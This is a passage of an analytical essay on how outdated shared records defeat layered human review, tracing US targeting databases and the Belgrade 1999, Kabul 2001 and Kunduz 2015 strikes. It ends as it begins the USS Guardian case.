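# Outdated shared records and correlated error in human-AI oversight

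## How target records are made, checked and allowed to age

Human oversight of an AI system usually means that a person reviews what the system proposes before anyone acts on it. How many mistakes the person catches depends on their skill, the time they have, and what they look at while reviewing. What they look at matters just as much when no computer is involved. Suppose a clerk copies a firm's address from a printed directory onto a parcel, and a colleague checks the label against the same directory. The firm moved two years ago, but the directory still lists the old address. The label matches, so the colleague approves it, and the parcel goes to the wrong building. The colleague worked carefully but could not have caught the mistake by checking the same directory, whereas a phone call to the firm would have exposed it.

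The directory is a shared record, meaning a database entry, map, image or document that both the proposer of a decision and its reviewers rely on. It is also a stale record, one that was once correct but no longer matches the world. The clerk and the colleague both went wrong for the same reason. Correlated errors are mistakes that two or more judges make together more often than they would by chance. Where such errors are likely, agreement between the judges is weaker evidence than it looks. The colleague carried out a circular check, which compares a claim with the record it came from and so cannot reveal an error in that record. The phone call would have supplied an independent source, meaning evidence that reaches the reviewer without passing through the record under review.

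Military targeting offers detailed cases of this failure because later inquiries try to trace who read which entry. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which US databases still placed at its old address. In *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999), George Tenet, then head of the CIA, testified that the reviewers' comparison of coordinates had been circular in this sense. In February 2026 a missile hit a school in Minab, Iran. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises reporting by the Los Angeles Times and others, the US military had once classified the building as a naval facility and nobody had updated the target database since. Several trained people can review such a target and all miss the error.

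### From nomination to strike

In *Inadvertent Bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, Yugoslavia, May 7, 1999*, John Hamre (1999), then US deputy secretary of defense, publicly outlined the targeting process for Congress. He divided it into guidance, development, approval and execution (the attack itself). In guidance, the president and commanders decide what their forces may attack. In development, staff build a file on each proposed target, and in approval, senior officers compare that file with the guidance.

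Most of the checking happens during development. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016) set detailed rules for this stage. Some details may have changed since then, but accounts from 2026 describe the same main steps. Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, has tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence since the Minab strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026).

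In an imaginary case, an analyst correctly recorded a walled compound as an army depot ten years ago. The army has since left and a clinic has opened in the main building, but nobody has changed the entry.

A planner looking for supply sites finds the depot in the Modernized Integrated Database, or MIDB, the US military's long-standing database of foreign facilities and forces, and nominates it. The depot's entry is the target record, which sets out what the site is, where it is and why forces may attack it. Steven Aftergood's *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy* (2016) quotes the manual's definition of a target as something that "performs a function for the adversary". The record therefore ties a place to a function, and this site's function has since changed. The planner could find that out from a recent photograph, a local map or somebody who has been there, but nothing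 in the database would prompt the planner to check.

Analysts with a special certificate then measure the exact points at which weapons will aim and store them in MIDB. If an aimpoint is wrong, the Joint Chiefs of Staff do not let anyone edit it; an analyst has to delete it and create another with a new identifier. This strict rule covers only position, so it does not help when a depot has become a clinic and its coordinates are still accurate. An analyst who measures from recent imagery does look at the site and might notice an ambulance bay, but the job is to measure a location, not to ask who uses the building. When a command gives this detailed work to another organisation, the request should state that each facility "is still present/has been verified", but a depot that has become a clinic still counts as present.

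The command then reviews the nomination for quality, mainly checking that the file is complete and properly documented, so a complete file on the depot passes.

Target vetting, a review of whether the intelligence behind a proposed target is accurate, is the step closest to an independent check. The command sends the file to the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the National Security Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which handles imagery and maps. They consider nine elements, including the site's location, its function and the sources for its description. Each agency can concur, concur with comments, disagree or abstain, and records its vote in MIDB. An agency with no intelligence of its own on the site must abstain and explain why. This rule is a sensible defence against agencies simply endorsing one another's files, and the Joint Chiefs strengthen it by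 barring commands from counting a missing vote as an abstention. The defence fails when an agency's own reporting is ten years old, because the agency can still concur in good faith.

Vetting is also slow. The standard allows ten working days for a batch of about 20 targets, or 48 hours if a command can justify the urgency. Commanders may skip vetting, although the Joint Chiefs advise against this and warn of greater risk. The Decoder reports that vetting was still optional in 2026, but one former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it for the opening strikes of a new campaign would be unthinkable.

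Target validation is a separate check of whether attacking the target would serve the mission and comply with the law and the rules of engagement. A legal adviser makes a recommendation and a senior officer decides, once when the target enters the plan and again before forces may engage it. An army depot would probably pass both times. The adviser could ask how recent the evidence is, but the file describes a depot, and the legal reasoning about a depot is sound.

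Staff also check the site and its surroundings against the no-strike list, which names places that forces may not attack, such as hospitals, schools and embassies. This check is not fully separate from the target lists, because the Joint Chiefs of Staff keep the no-strike list in MIDB under the same heading, "for ease of use". If nobody has added the clinic to the list, the search finds nothing, and staff cannot tell from that result whether the area is clear or the list is incomplete. Hamre thought the concept of the no-strike system was sound but the system itself was inadequate, because it depended on databases that staff did not update well enough.

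At approval, senior officers ask how the target relates to the military goal and how much unintended damage to expect. They can only weigh doubts that someone lower down has written into the file, and in 1999 they did not ask whether the site was correctly labelled. "We assume that the target has been properly located," Hamre told Congress, adding that officers would have questioned the location if the file had shown how the analyst determined it.

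The person who releases the weapon has the last chance to catch an outdated record. The Independent's *Old intelligence and AI?* (2026) quotes General Alexus Grynkewich, head of US European Command, telling Congress in March 2026 that he had personally assessed the chance of civilian harm whenever he released a weapon. A pilot who can see the compound might notice patients at the door, but a ship's crew launching a cruise missile cannot see the target and relies on the coordinates it receives.

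### Who keeps the database

DIA is responsible for MIDB as a whole. According to The Independent, each facility has an identification number, known as a "basic encyclopedia" or BE number, and various military agencies and commands maintain the intelligence filed under it. The Decoder dates the system to the 1980s, but AFCEA, a professional association for military communications and intelligence, says it was designed in the 1990s. AFCEA also quotes Katherine Bukolt, the head of the replacement programme, comparing it to a spreadsheet. Route Fifty's *DIA preps for next-gen data environment* (2019) described physical servers spread over several networks, with staff typing in the data by hand.

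Under the 2016 standards, only accounts belonging to the "responsible producer" for a subject can create, update or delete records in the controlled part of MIDB. Everyone else sends that producer a change request. The restriction is reasonable, because letting anyone edit the database would cause other problems. But an analyst who notices the clinic may be unable to correct the depot entry, and the correction then depends on another office's priorities.

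The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. Its report *Defense Intelligence* (2020) found that MIDB relied heavily on people to update records, lacked the capacity to store everything that forces needed, and fed hundreds of other intelligence, planning and operations tools. The last finding matters most for checking targets, because a reviewer who is reassured to find the same description of the depot in a second program may be reading the same entry twice.

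The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB, the authoritative target database. A correction that an analyst files elsewhere may therefore never reach MIDB, even though an error in MIDB can reach many screens.

### Why records go stale

Some ageing is unavoidable. Tenet told Congress that keeping databases current for cities around the globe was impossible, and that a city map is out of date the day after it appears. Buildings can change use without changing shape, and overhead imagery shows shape better than use.

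Expiry dates are meant to limit the damage. Each command sets a limit based on the intelligence cut-off date, which marks how recent the supporting intelligence is. A target that exceeds the limit comes off the list and should be vetted and validated again before it returns. Commands should also review the target lists attached to their war plans at least every three years. Otherwise, the Joint Chiefs of Staff ask commands to monitor approved targets continually, but to vet them again only if someone has observed a significant change in what the site does. This saves the agencies a great deal of work. But fresh vetting of the depot is the step most likely to reveal the clinic, and unless the target has expired, a command will not order it until someone notices a change.

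A recent date on an entry also does not guarantee that anyone has reassessed the target. An analyst can open a new image of the compound, see nothing that contradicts the word "depot", and renew the entry. The blogger dolos (2026), who served as an intelligence officer in the 1999 air war, writes in *27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets* that an existing assessment has "a certain inertia", because after hundreds of targets it is easier to leave an entry alone than to make a fuss about changing it. This is one person's experience, but it fits the incentives Tenet described. Managers gave database work low priority and cut it early when resources were tight, and the people who did it found it unrewarding and unappreciated. Tenet put more blame on how the agencies used their resources than on how much they had, because they had moved people to current operations for too long.

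Target data for Syria in the mid-2010s was still sometimes 10 or 20 years old, according to The Decoder, which cites the Los Angeles Times. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who led the Pentagon's early AI work, told the newspaper that targeting had declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it.

Protected sites get less attention in the databases than targets do. "The data bases are constructed to catalog targets not non-targets," Tenet said, and diplomatic buildings got relatively little attention because nobody planned to attack them. This priority is understandable, since an unrecorded missile battery can shoot down an aircraft, but it makes no-strike checks less reliable because they depend on the entries analysts have had least reason to maintain. When a depot becomes a clinic, somebody has to correct the target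 record and also add a protected site, and it is not obvious who would do the second.

### The planned replacement

DIA began work in 2018 on the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System, or MARS, which is to replace MIDB. GAO described a plan for five modules, covering infrastructure, the organisation and strength of foreign forces, data for weapons and other military systems, cyberspace, and space. DIA released a basic version of the infrastructure module in May 2020. It planned to automate much of the data entry and add publicly available information, which MIDB does not contain. Users also asked to see patterns of activity at a facility over time. Public information could help expose stale records because a local directory or a clinic's website would be an independent source. Activity patterns could also help, since people arriving each morning with children would suggest that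 a compound is not a depot.

GAO's auditors also listed risks, some of which could produce new errors. DIA intended to let anyone in defence intelligence add or update records, but it was unclear how the agency would check those changes in good time. The technology for automating data entry and for showing analysts how the algorithms had reached a result was immature. Modernising just three targeting systems to take full advantage of MARS would cost $155 million, according to one early estimate. GAO made a single recommendation, for a comprehensive plan to involve the system's future users, who were unsure what DIA was doing with their feedback. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence agreed with the recommendation.

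ExecutiveGov reported that DIA aimed for its new platform to reach full capability in 2025, but by October 2024 the agency expected full operation in 2026, about a year later than it had first planned (Defense One, 2024). Defense Daily's *DIA’s New Military Intelligence Platform Nearing Full Operational Capability* gave a more precise forecast of early 2026, when DIA would retire MIDB.

According to reporting summarised by The Decoder, MIDB was still central to US targeting in late June 2026, and the move to MARS was years behind schedule. When Bloomberg asked DIA about the flaws and the delay, a spokesperson spoke in general terms about the thoroughness of its analysts. DIA had told GAO in 2020 that the two systems would run in parallel during the transition, without significant upgrades to MIDB. That transition has probably not ended as of late 2026, so planners probably still depend on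 MIDB.

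## Belgrade, 1999: an embassy listed at its old address

NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in 1999 to end its government's repression in Kosovo. The campaign went on longer than the allies had hoped, and commanders kept asking for more targets. In March, CIA officers began considering the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, which bought equipment for the Yugoslav military. The CIA did not normally assemble complete target files with coordinates, and its director, George Tenet, told Congress that this was the only target it nominated. On the night of 7 May, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy, which the file had misidentified as the directorate's headquarters.

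Two mistakes together caused the strike. A CIA officer looking for the directorate chose the wrong building, and the databases that should have shown an embassy there still listed it at an address China had left in 1996. Only the second mistake came from an outdated record, since the directorate's coordinates had never been right.

### From a street address to a building

The CIA had the directorate's street address, Bulevar Umetnosti 2 in New Belgrade, and it was probably correct. But a satellite-guided bomb needs coordinates, so in mid-April staff searched for the building on three maps: local commercial maps from 1989 and 1996, and a US government map from 1997. None showed the directorate. *Pickering on Embassy Bombing* (Pickering, 1999), the US under secretary of state's official explanation to the Chinese government, also described what each map showed for the embassy. The 1989 map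 predated the embassy's move, and the 1996 map omitted the embassy. The 1997 map put it at its former site in Old Belgrade and showed an unnamed building at its actual location.

The officer then used "intersection" and "resection", techniques that the US military teaches for estimating a distant object's location. On the 1997 map, the officer marked three buildings whose addresses the CIA already had: the Hyatt hotel, the Intercontinental hotel and the headquarters of the Serbian Socialist Party. All three stood about a mile east of Bulevar Umetnosti. The officer drew parallel lines from them across the boulevard and gave each crossing point the house number of the building where its line began. The officer then used those numbers to work out where number 2 should be.

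This method works only if parallel streets share the same sequence of numbers, keep odd and even numbers on the same sides, and continue the sequence when a street changes its name. Pickering conceded that several of those assumptions were wrong. The building the officer chose stood on a small side street about 300 metres from the real headquarters.

The method was a reasonable way to narrow a search to a few blocks, but its result went into the target file as an ordinary set of coordinates, with no warning about how the officer had arrived at them. The CIA reviewed the nomination at three meetings, where nobody explained or questioned the method. The identification "took on the mantle of fact", in Tenet's words. The CIA had no written procedure for this kind of work, and although its staff had talked about creating one for this unusual case, they never did. Tenet admitted that he would have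 approved the package himself, because he would have assumed that people at the working level had already asked the right questions.

The CIA sent the package to the Pentagon and, for information, to its representative at European Command, the US headquarters for operations in Europe. Sending it to both at once may have added to the confusion. European Command went ahead with the target without the review by other agencies that should have taken place in Washington. When the package came back from Europe looking complete, Pentagon officials took it at face value.

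### Several databases, one old address

Three years after the embassy moved, every US database that listed it still placed it at the old site, about four miles away. Pickering told the Chinese that the target and no-strike databases "were not independently constructed", which is why the outdated entry appeared in one after another.

According to Tenet, a correct entry would have exposed the location error. This is plausible because staff compared the coordinates with lists of protected sites, and an embassy at exactly that point would have been hard to miss. A correct entry might also have helped earlier. Mapmakers draw on the same databases, so a better 1997 map would have shown the words "Chinese embassy" on the building the officer picked.

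Still, this safeguard would have worked only because the wrong building happened to be an embassy. If the officer's lines had led to an ordinary office block, a perfect list of embassies would not have caught the mistake. A reporter made a similar point at a Pentagon briefing three days after the strike, saying that the bombs had hit the wrong building and that it could have been a hospital or something else (U.S. Department of Defense, *May 10 Background Briefing on China Embassy Bombing*, 1999).

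The old address seems more likely to have resulted from the low priority of database work than from neglect of the region. At the July hearing, Nancy Pelosi, then a member of the House intelligence committee, said one agency had reported that Yugoslavia was at the lowest intelligence priority. Tenet "vehemently" disagreed and said the Balkans had been near the top for years, but he later conceded that work on the databases might not have had the same priority as the region itself. Hess (2000) reported in *Secret CIA Document Spelled Out Intelligence Failures*, for United Press International, that two months before the strike Tenet had written in a secret strategy document that databases had to be accurate all the time, not only after a crisis had begun.

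### Why the reviews were circular

Reviewers at European Command and on the Joint Staff in the Pentagon checked the coordinates on the target's data sheet against a database. An analyst at the National Imagery and Mapping Agency, which made the military's maps, had entered the database information for the same target. Tenet called this a "circular process" that left the United States "susceptible to a single point of data base failure".

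The comparison would have caught a digit mistyped between the database and the sheet. But both sets of figures pointed to the same wrong building, so they matched, and they would still have matched if ten more headquarters had repeated the comparison.

Reviewers also had satellite images, which did not come from the database. The images showed a building of five or six storeys, a lower one that looked like a warehouse, and a surrounding fence or wall, with no visible flag or seal. One official at the May briefing said that nothing about the site "would scream embassy" and that it fitted the general description of a headquarters. That was true, but a great many buildings fit the same description. The images were consistent with the label in the file, and nobody used them to check whether another label would fit equally well.

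The reviewers did consider the risk to civilians. They noticed an athletic facility nearby, and planners chose to strike at midnight partly to make sure that nobody would be using it. According to the same briefing, cross-checks against the no-strike list and other records regularly led commanders to abandon targets in this campaign. In this case, though, people assessed the possible damage to the surroundings but assumed that the building had been identified correctly. Tenet said that "everybody assumed that there would be another check someplace else."

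Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several safeguards fail at once for a single reason. Belgrade had two such causes. One set of wrong coordinates made the comparisons in Europe and Washington worthless, and one old address made every search for protected sites nearby worthless too. The old embassy address would have done no harm that night if the coordinates had been right.

### What people already knew

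American officials had visited the embassy several times, and some CIA and Defense Department employees knew where it was. Its correct address was in the phone book and on the diplomatic list. A 1997 intelligence report also gave the correct address, but the report was mainly about something else and nobody copied the address into a database.

That report was hard to find even for people looking for it. At the May briefing, officials said they had searched their message files and found nothing about the embassy's move. Pickering could not tell the Chinese about the 1997 report until June.

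Investigators later found maps that showed the embassy in the right place. One was a promotional map from a Belgrade bank, according to TIME's *How Spooks Botched Belgrade Bombing*. Other maps were wrong, including some that the Yugoslav government had produced after 1996. A reviewer who checked one more map could therefore have got a second wrong answer from a source unconnected to the American databases.

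Nobody had a specific duty to report the move. When a reporter asked who was responsible, the official replied, "Anybody." Tenet and Pickering both stressed that the people reviewing the target had no reason to ask where the Chinese embassy was, since they had no plans to attack it. This is fair, but it does not excuse much, because the reviewers could have shown the picture to a colleague who had lived in Belgrade and asked what the building was, without having China in mind.

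### Two calls to Naples

One intelligence officer doubted that the building was the directorate's headquarters. *CIA sacks officer over China embassy bombing* (Dejevsky, 2000) reports that he was on loan to the CIA from another agency and that targeting was not his job. He heard about the target nomination by chance and remembered seeing information a few years earlier that placed the headquarters a block away.

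On Tuesday 4 May he telephoned the officer responsible for the target at the US task force in Naples. He explained what he remembered and said he was trying to resolve the discrepancy. That evening he got information that tended to confirm his belief. He did not manage to pass it on before leaving for two days of training, and he did not yet know that the headquarters was on the target list.

He returned to his office on the afternoon of Friday 7 May and learned that the strike would take place that night. He could not reach the officer he had spoken to on Tuesday, but he got through to another in Naples and found out that the aircraft was already on its way.

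Recollections of that last conversation differ. The caller was trying to say that the building might not be the directorate's headquarters. The people in Naples said they took him to mean that it was another of the directorate's sites, and so still a legitimate target. Neither side took the matter to a senior commander. People at the military headquarters had the authority to stop a strike, and Hamre told the committee that officers had held off on other strikes when late information came in. Committee staff interviewed the caller and the officers he had spoken to, and the committee's chairman, Porter Goss, said it looked like simple miscommunication.

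The caller never suspected that the building was an embassy, and he did not need to. An official at the May briefing said that if somebody had suggested it was a furniture factory, "we wouldn't have struck it". The caller had raised much the same kind of doubt, but informally and, the second time, when the bomber was already in the air. His memory was an independent source, and his first warning reached the right headquarters three days before the strike, but the people who heard it had no procedure for dealing with it.

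The committee's senior Democrat, Julian Dixon, said that even a successful call would not have shown that the system worked. He was right, because the officer had come across the target by accident.

Just before midnight in Belgrade, a B-2 bomber from Missouri dropped five 2,000-pound bombs, which hit the building the crew had aimed at. The bombs killed three Chinese journalists and injured at least 20 other people. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Strong Protest by the Chinese Government Against The Bombing* identifies the journalists as Shao Yunhuan, Xu Xinghu and Zhu Ying.

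### The promised reforms

Three days later the secretary of defense, William Cohen, announced the first changes, which *Chinese Embassy Bombing in Belgrade* (Dumbaugh, 2000) summarised for Congress. The State Department would tell the intelligence agencies whenever a foreign embassy moved or opened. The Defense Intelligence Agency and the mapping agency would set up quick procedures for correcting the databases of protected sites. Pickering added that the government had issued new maps of Belgrade and would ask other governments and organisations where their buildings were. These measures addressed the outdated embassy address, but they still depended on one person sending a report and another entering it, a process that had failed in 1997.

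Other reforms addressed the misidentification of the building. Hamre suggested that a target file should describe how the analyst had located the site, with a higher standard for city offices than for large and distinctive structures such as refineries. At the hearing he said that the file would also have to state how confident the analysts were. Requiring this information was probably the most useful change proposed, because it would have shown reviewers the house-number method.

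Tenet wanted people who knew a city, such as the CIA's chief of station and the defence attaché, to study the satellite picture and sign off on what it showed. Hamre, testifying beside him, said it would be much harder to have someone with local knowledge look at every target in a big war, noting that the military had handled 2,000 strikes a night in the 1991 Gulf War. But he agreed that such people should help compile the no-strike list.

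The CIA's own role in targeting after the strike is less clear. Tenet told the committee that the agency should continue targeting work under stricter rules, while TIME cited an official who said it had quickly withdrawn from that work. In April 2000 Tenet dismissed one officer, reprimanded six managers and commended the man who had made the calls.

### One misidentification in 900 targets

Hamre told Congress that American and allied forces had attacked over 900 targets and that the embassy was the only one they had misidentified during target development. He concluded that the system for locating targets had worked for 99.9 percent of them.

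The figure shows that errors of this kind were uncommon among the cases that came to light, but it is weak evidence about the cases that did not. Bombing an embassy brings an immediate protest from a foreign government, and the Pentagon knew of its mistake within hours. If bombs had instead destroyed an empty office that analysts had mislabelled as military, perhaps nobody would have told the Pentagon. Hamre also reported 30 incidents of unintended damage. Investigators had not yet established whether 14 of them had human or mechanical causes, so it was too early to call the embassy error unique.

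Even if every error had surfaced, one error in 900 targets would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 36,000 to 1 in 160 (95% confidence interval). The targets also varied in difficulty. Hamre said that a refinery is easy to recognise in a picture and that an office building in a major city is dramatically harder to locate, but he did not say how many of the 900 were office buildings. The method of matching house numbers failed in what Pickering said was its only use for targeting.

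The figure also doesn't measure how well the reviews caught wrong locations, which would require knowing how many wrong locations reached the reviewers and how many they found. The public testimony includes one that the reviewers received and missed.

### The dispute over intent

China never accepted that the strike was a mistake. Its foreign minister, Tang Jiaxuan, told Pickering so in June 1999, according to Chinese state media quoted in CBS News' *Envoy Fails To Soothe Beijing*. The government rejected the American account again after the CIA's disciplinary review. In *Spokesman on the Briefing by the US on its review results* (2000), the Ministry of Foreign Affairs objected that the embassy had unmistakable symbols and was on American maps, while the directorate was not a secret agency and its building, half a kilometre away, looked completely different. It also found it hard to believe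 that several people had neglected their duties and that every level of review had then missed the error.

There is no sign that the reviewers knew what the real headquarters looked like, which makes the argument about the buildings' appearance less convincing. The claim about American maps conflicts with Pickering's description of the 1997 map. The failures were not separate, since reviewers who all relied on the same coordinates and the same old address would be expected to miss the error together. This weakens the ministry's last point, which is the most natural one because a long run of separate failures does look suspicious.

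In October 1999 the British newspaper the Observer reported that NATO had deliberately bombed the embassy because it was rebroadcasting Yugoslav army communications. The Irish Times' *Britain denies Chinese embassy bombed deliberately by NATO* summarised the evidence. An unnamed NATO intelligence officer said that Yugoslav signals stopped for 24 hours after a strike on President Milosevic's residence, then resumed from the embassy compound. A NATO flight control officer in Naples said that a map of "non-targets" had shown the embassy in its correct place, and NATO reportedly took it off the list later. If these accounts are true, the embassy's entry was up to date and Belgrade is not an example of a shared outdated record.

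The Observer had worked with the Danish newspaper Politiken. The media-watch group FAIR counted half a dozen current and former officials from NATO countries, including a four-star general, among the sources (*new york times on chinese embassy bombing*). That makes the story more than a rumour, but the sources were anonymous, so outsiders cannot question them or see what they saw. Robin Cook, the British foreign secretary, said he knew of "not a single shred of evidence" for the story.

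Pickering argued that the bombing was unintentional, partly because Washington needed China's support at the UN Security Council to settle the Kosovo conflict and bombing its embassy would jeopardize that support. He also argued that a conspiracy was inconceivable because the errors had occurred in three "separate and independent areas", some of them as early as 1997. The dates make it very unlikely that anyone planted the old address to cause the bombing. They do not rule out that someone knew about the error and exploited it, but investigators found no evidence of this.

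William Arkin, a former US Army intelligence officer who had just criticised NATO's conduct in a report for Human Rights Watch, gave some support to the American account. Salon (2000) reported that he had studied the bombing sites and concluded that the embassy strike was accidental. In the BBC's *The night the US bombed a Chinese embassy*, former NATO officials pointed out that no clear evidence of intent had emerged in 20 years. The reporter Steven Lee Myers told the Columbia Journalism Review that no other journalist had been able to confirm the main claims in the Observer and Politiken. The two papers' reporters still stood by their work in 2019.

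An accident is considerably more likely than a deliberate attack on the public evidence, but most of that evidence comes from the government that dropped the bombs. The House committee's staff provided a real check by reading the original targeting documents and interviewing the people on both ends of the phone calls. But they also worked for the United States, and some details remained classified.

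## Kabul, Kunduz and the USS Guardian: correct information that did not prevent the error

In Belgrade the no-strike databases had the wrong address for the embassy, and Tenet thought a correct entry would have exposed the mistake. His argument holds only if people use a correct entry when there is one. In Kabul in 2001, in Kunduz in 2015 and aboard the minesweeper USS Guardian in 2013, the error happened even though some part of the US government already had accurate information about the location.

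A correct record that goes unused can lead to the same damage as a stale one, but updating the record fixes only the second problem. An auditor who checks a correct record for accuracy will find nothing wrong, because the failure happens later. Perhaps nobody looked up the entry, or it never reached the people who needed it, or they saw it and believed something else.

### Kabul, October 2001

At about 1:30 p.m. on 16 October 2001, a US Navy F/A-18 jet dropped 1,000-pound bombs on a warehouse compound in northern Kabul where the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) kept relief supplies. The bombs wounded a guard, destroyed a building that held blankets, tarpaulins and plastic sheeting, and set fire to another that held food. Ten days later, American aircraft bombed the compound again.

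The ICRC's *Afghanistan, Operation “Enduring Freedom”* reprints the press releases in which the organisation gave its account. Each roof had a red cross three metres wide on a white background. After the first strike, the ICRC told the US authorities "once again" where its facilities were. This implies an earlier notice, but the ICRC did not give its date or name the office that received it. According to RFE/RL (2001), the ICRC also complained on the day of the strike, to the US embassy in Pakistan and through its headquarters in Geneva. After the second strike, CNN (2001) broadcast a statement in which an ICRC spokesman, Mario Musa, described reminding the US government of the location of a "very clearly identified and marked installation".

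The Pentagon explained the first strike within hours. The U.S. Department of Defense's *U.S. Inadvertently Strikes ICRC Warehouses* (2001) states that the buildings were among a series of warehouses US forces targeted because the Taliban stored military equipment in them, and that military vehicles had been nearby. The same statement, quoted in Mail & Guardian's *US blows up Red Cross warehouse by mistake* (2001), says that US forces "did not know that ICRC was using one or more warehouses".

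Both accounts can be true, because one office can receive a letter that the office planning a strike has not seen. But the vehicles were weak evidence, because even military vehicles parked near a row of warehouses show little about who uses each warehouse.

By the second strike, the Pentagon could no longer claim that it did not know the ICRC was using the warehouses. US Central Command's statement, which the ICRC also reprints, described two waves. At about 4.30 a.m. Kabul time on 26 October, two F/A-18s each dropped a 2,000-pound GPS-guided bomb on the warehouses. At about the same time, an F/A-18 aiming for the warehouses dropped a 500-pound bomb on a residential area about 700 feet south of them, apparently because the bomb's guidance malfunctioned. Eight hours after the first wave, two B-52s dropped six more 2,000-pound bombs on the complex. Three of the four buildings that the first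 strike had left standing caught fire. They held most of the food and blankets that the ICRC was distributing to about 55,000 disabled and other vulnerable people. The ICRC had also notified the US of this distribution.

ICRC staff reported two bombs from a large, slow aircraft at about 11.30 a.m., while Central Command's times put the B-52s there an hour later. Central Command also reported that six warehouses were hit, but the ICRC had only five buildings in the compound. Both sides agree that American aircraft hit the same place twice.

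Central Command preliminarily attributed the second strike to "a human error in the targeting process", and no fuller official explanation of why the first strike didn't prevent it seems to have become public. In that second attack, fighters and heavy bombers hit the same complex eight hours apart, so a pilot's momentary confusion is an unlikely cause. Planners had probably kept the complex on a target list, or put it back on one. By then they could have learned who used the warehouses from a Pentagon press release.

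The people who answered the ICRC's complaint may not have been the people who maintained the target list. If so, the first strike could even have made the second more likely. Officers who find most of a target still standing after an attack have a reason to send aircraft back, unless someone has told them it should never have been a target.

Central Command's statement also said the Taliban had "previously" used the warehouses. If the Taliban had moved out before the first strike, the target record was stale as well. By the second strike the correction existed and was public, so the military most likely failed to consult it, although the ICRC's notices may never have reached anyone beyond the diplomats who received them.

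### Kunduz, October 2015

In the autumn of 2015 the Taliban overran Kunduz, in northern Afghanistan, and US special forces fought alongside Afghan troops there. At 2.08 a.m. on 3 October an AC-130U gunship, a large aircraft that circles its target and fires cannon from one side, began shooting at a trauma hospital run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), or Doctors Without Borders. It kept firing for about half an hour.

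Three generals from outside Afghanistan led the US military's investigation, and their team interviewed more than 65 witnesses. U.S. Central Command's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan* gives the investigators' count of at least 30 dead and 37 injured. Doctors Without Borders (MSF) later raised the number of dead to 42. The crew had meant to hit an insurgent-controlled building about 400 metres away. Doctors Without Borders' *MSF's questions response US military investigation attack MSF hospital Kunduz* identifies that building as a compound of the National Directorate of Security, Afghanistan's intelligence agency.

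MSF had given the hospital's correct coordinates to several US officials, and staff had entered them properly in the no-strike database. An audit of the database the day before the strike would have found no error in the hospital's entry.

The crew did not have the list. *'Fog of War' Led to Deadly Kunduz Hospital Strike* (2016) reports that the gunship took off 69 minutes early because the mission was urgent. General Joseph Votel, the head of Central Command, confirmed that the early launch was why nobody had loaded the list onto the aircraft's systems (*Pentagon denies war crimes allegations in Kunduz hospital killings*, The Intercept, 2016). The crew also left without a proper briefing from senior commanders (The Washington Times, 2016).

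The crew might still have received the list in the air, and PBS's *Punishments but no criminal charges in U.S. attack on hospital* mentions a person who emailed the data to the aircraft. But one of the gunship's main communications systems failed on the way to Kunduz. General John Campbell, who commanded US forces in Afghanistan, said the failure prevented the crew from sending video or exchanging email with headquarters (Campbell (2015), in *Statement on the Kunduz MSF Hospital Investigation*). Email was a reasonable backup for a hurried launch, but it depended on equipment that could fail.

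Without the list, the crew had to identify the right building from coordinates and a description. *Pentagon will not prosecute troops involved bombing Afghan hospital* (Vincens, 2016) reported that the aircraft had flown off course. Campbell said that it was several miles outside its normal orbit, where its sensors were less accurate, and that the intended target's coordinates led the crew to an open field. The crew looked for the nearest large building and found the hospital, which generally matched the description of the Taliban-held compound they had received from the ground.

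When the gunship moved closer, the coordinates led its targeting system to the correct building, so the crew now had two candidates. Bangor Daily News' *Pentagon strike on hospital in Afghanistan not a war crime* (2016) reports that recorded conversations showed some hesitation among the crew. But after an exchange with the ground commander and the soldier who was guiding the aircraft, they aimed at the hospital again. That soldier believed he was directing them to the Taliban compound. He and the crew agreed on a description that fitted both buildings, so he could not tell from their agreement which one the crew was looking at. MSF later asked which forces on the ground, if any, had been able to see the intended target.

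The ground commander authorised the attack after hearing machine-gun fire in the area. The investigators found no hostile activity at the hospital that would have justified a strike, and concluded that he had broken the rules of engagement. They also noted that the hospital had no internationally recognised medical symbol that the crew could readily see at night.

Headquarters had one more chance to use the list before the shooting started. According to Campbell, about a minute before firing, the crew told its headquarters at Bagram air base that it was about to fire and gave the coordinates of the building it was aiming at, which were the hospital's. Headquarters staff had access to the no-strike list but did not notice that the coordinates matched an entry on it. They had very little time and believed that troops on the ground urgently needed help. But a computer can compare one pair of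 coordinates with a list in well under a minute, so an automatic check would have been possible if somebody had set it up in advance.

MSF staff began calling US officials at about 2.19 a.m., eleven minutes into the attack. They were an independent source, like the officer who telephoned Naples in 1999. But with fighting all around the city, it was not clear at first who was firing on the hospital, and officers relayed the messages through several levels of command. The special forces commander halted the strike at about 2.38 a.m., nineteen minutes after the first call. The investigators judged that several people had not done enough during that time. MSF has asked how many warnings came from Afghan special forces, and why nobody called off the attack earlier.

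Campbell called the strike an "avoidable accident caused primarily by human error", and the investigators identified 16 service members, one of them a general, for possible discipline. People did make errors, especially when the crew turned back to the hospital, but the procedures also let an aircraft leave without the no-strike list and then rely on a single communications link to get it. Later reforms partly addressed this. U.S. Central Command's *CENTCOM releases investigation into airstrike on Doctors Without Borders trauma center* (2016) reports that aircraft systems in Afghanistan now come with the list preloaded, so crews depend less on communications after take-off. US Forces-Afghanistan, which Campbell had led, also gave MSF's leaders direct contact details for its command centre.

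Headquarters had a list but failed to consult it. The crew had no list when it was choosing between two buildings, so the main fault at Kunduz was that the list had not been delivered to the crew.

### The USS Guardian, January 2013

Unlike the two strikes, the loss of the USS Guardian was a navigation accident, and nobody died. It is comparable to them because an independent source conflicted with the faulty record, and the captain knew this before his ship hit the reef.

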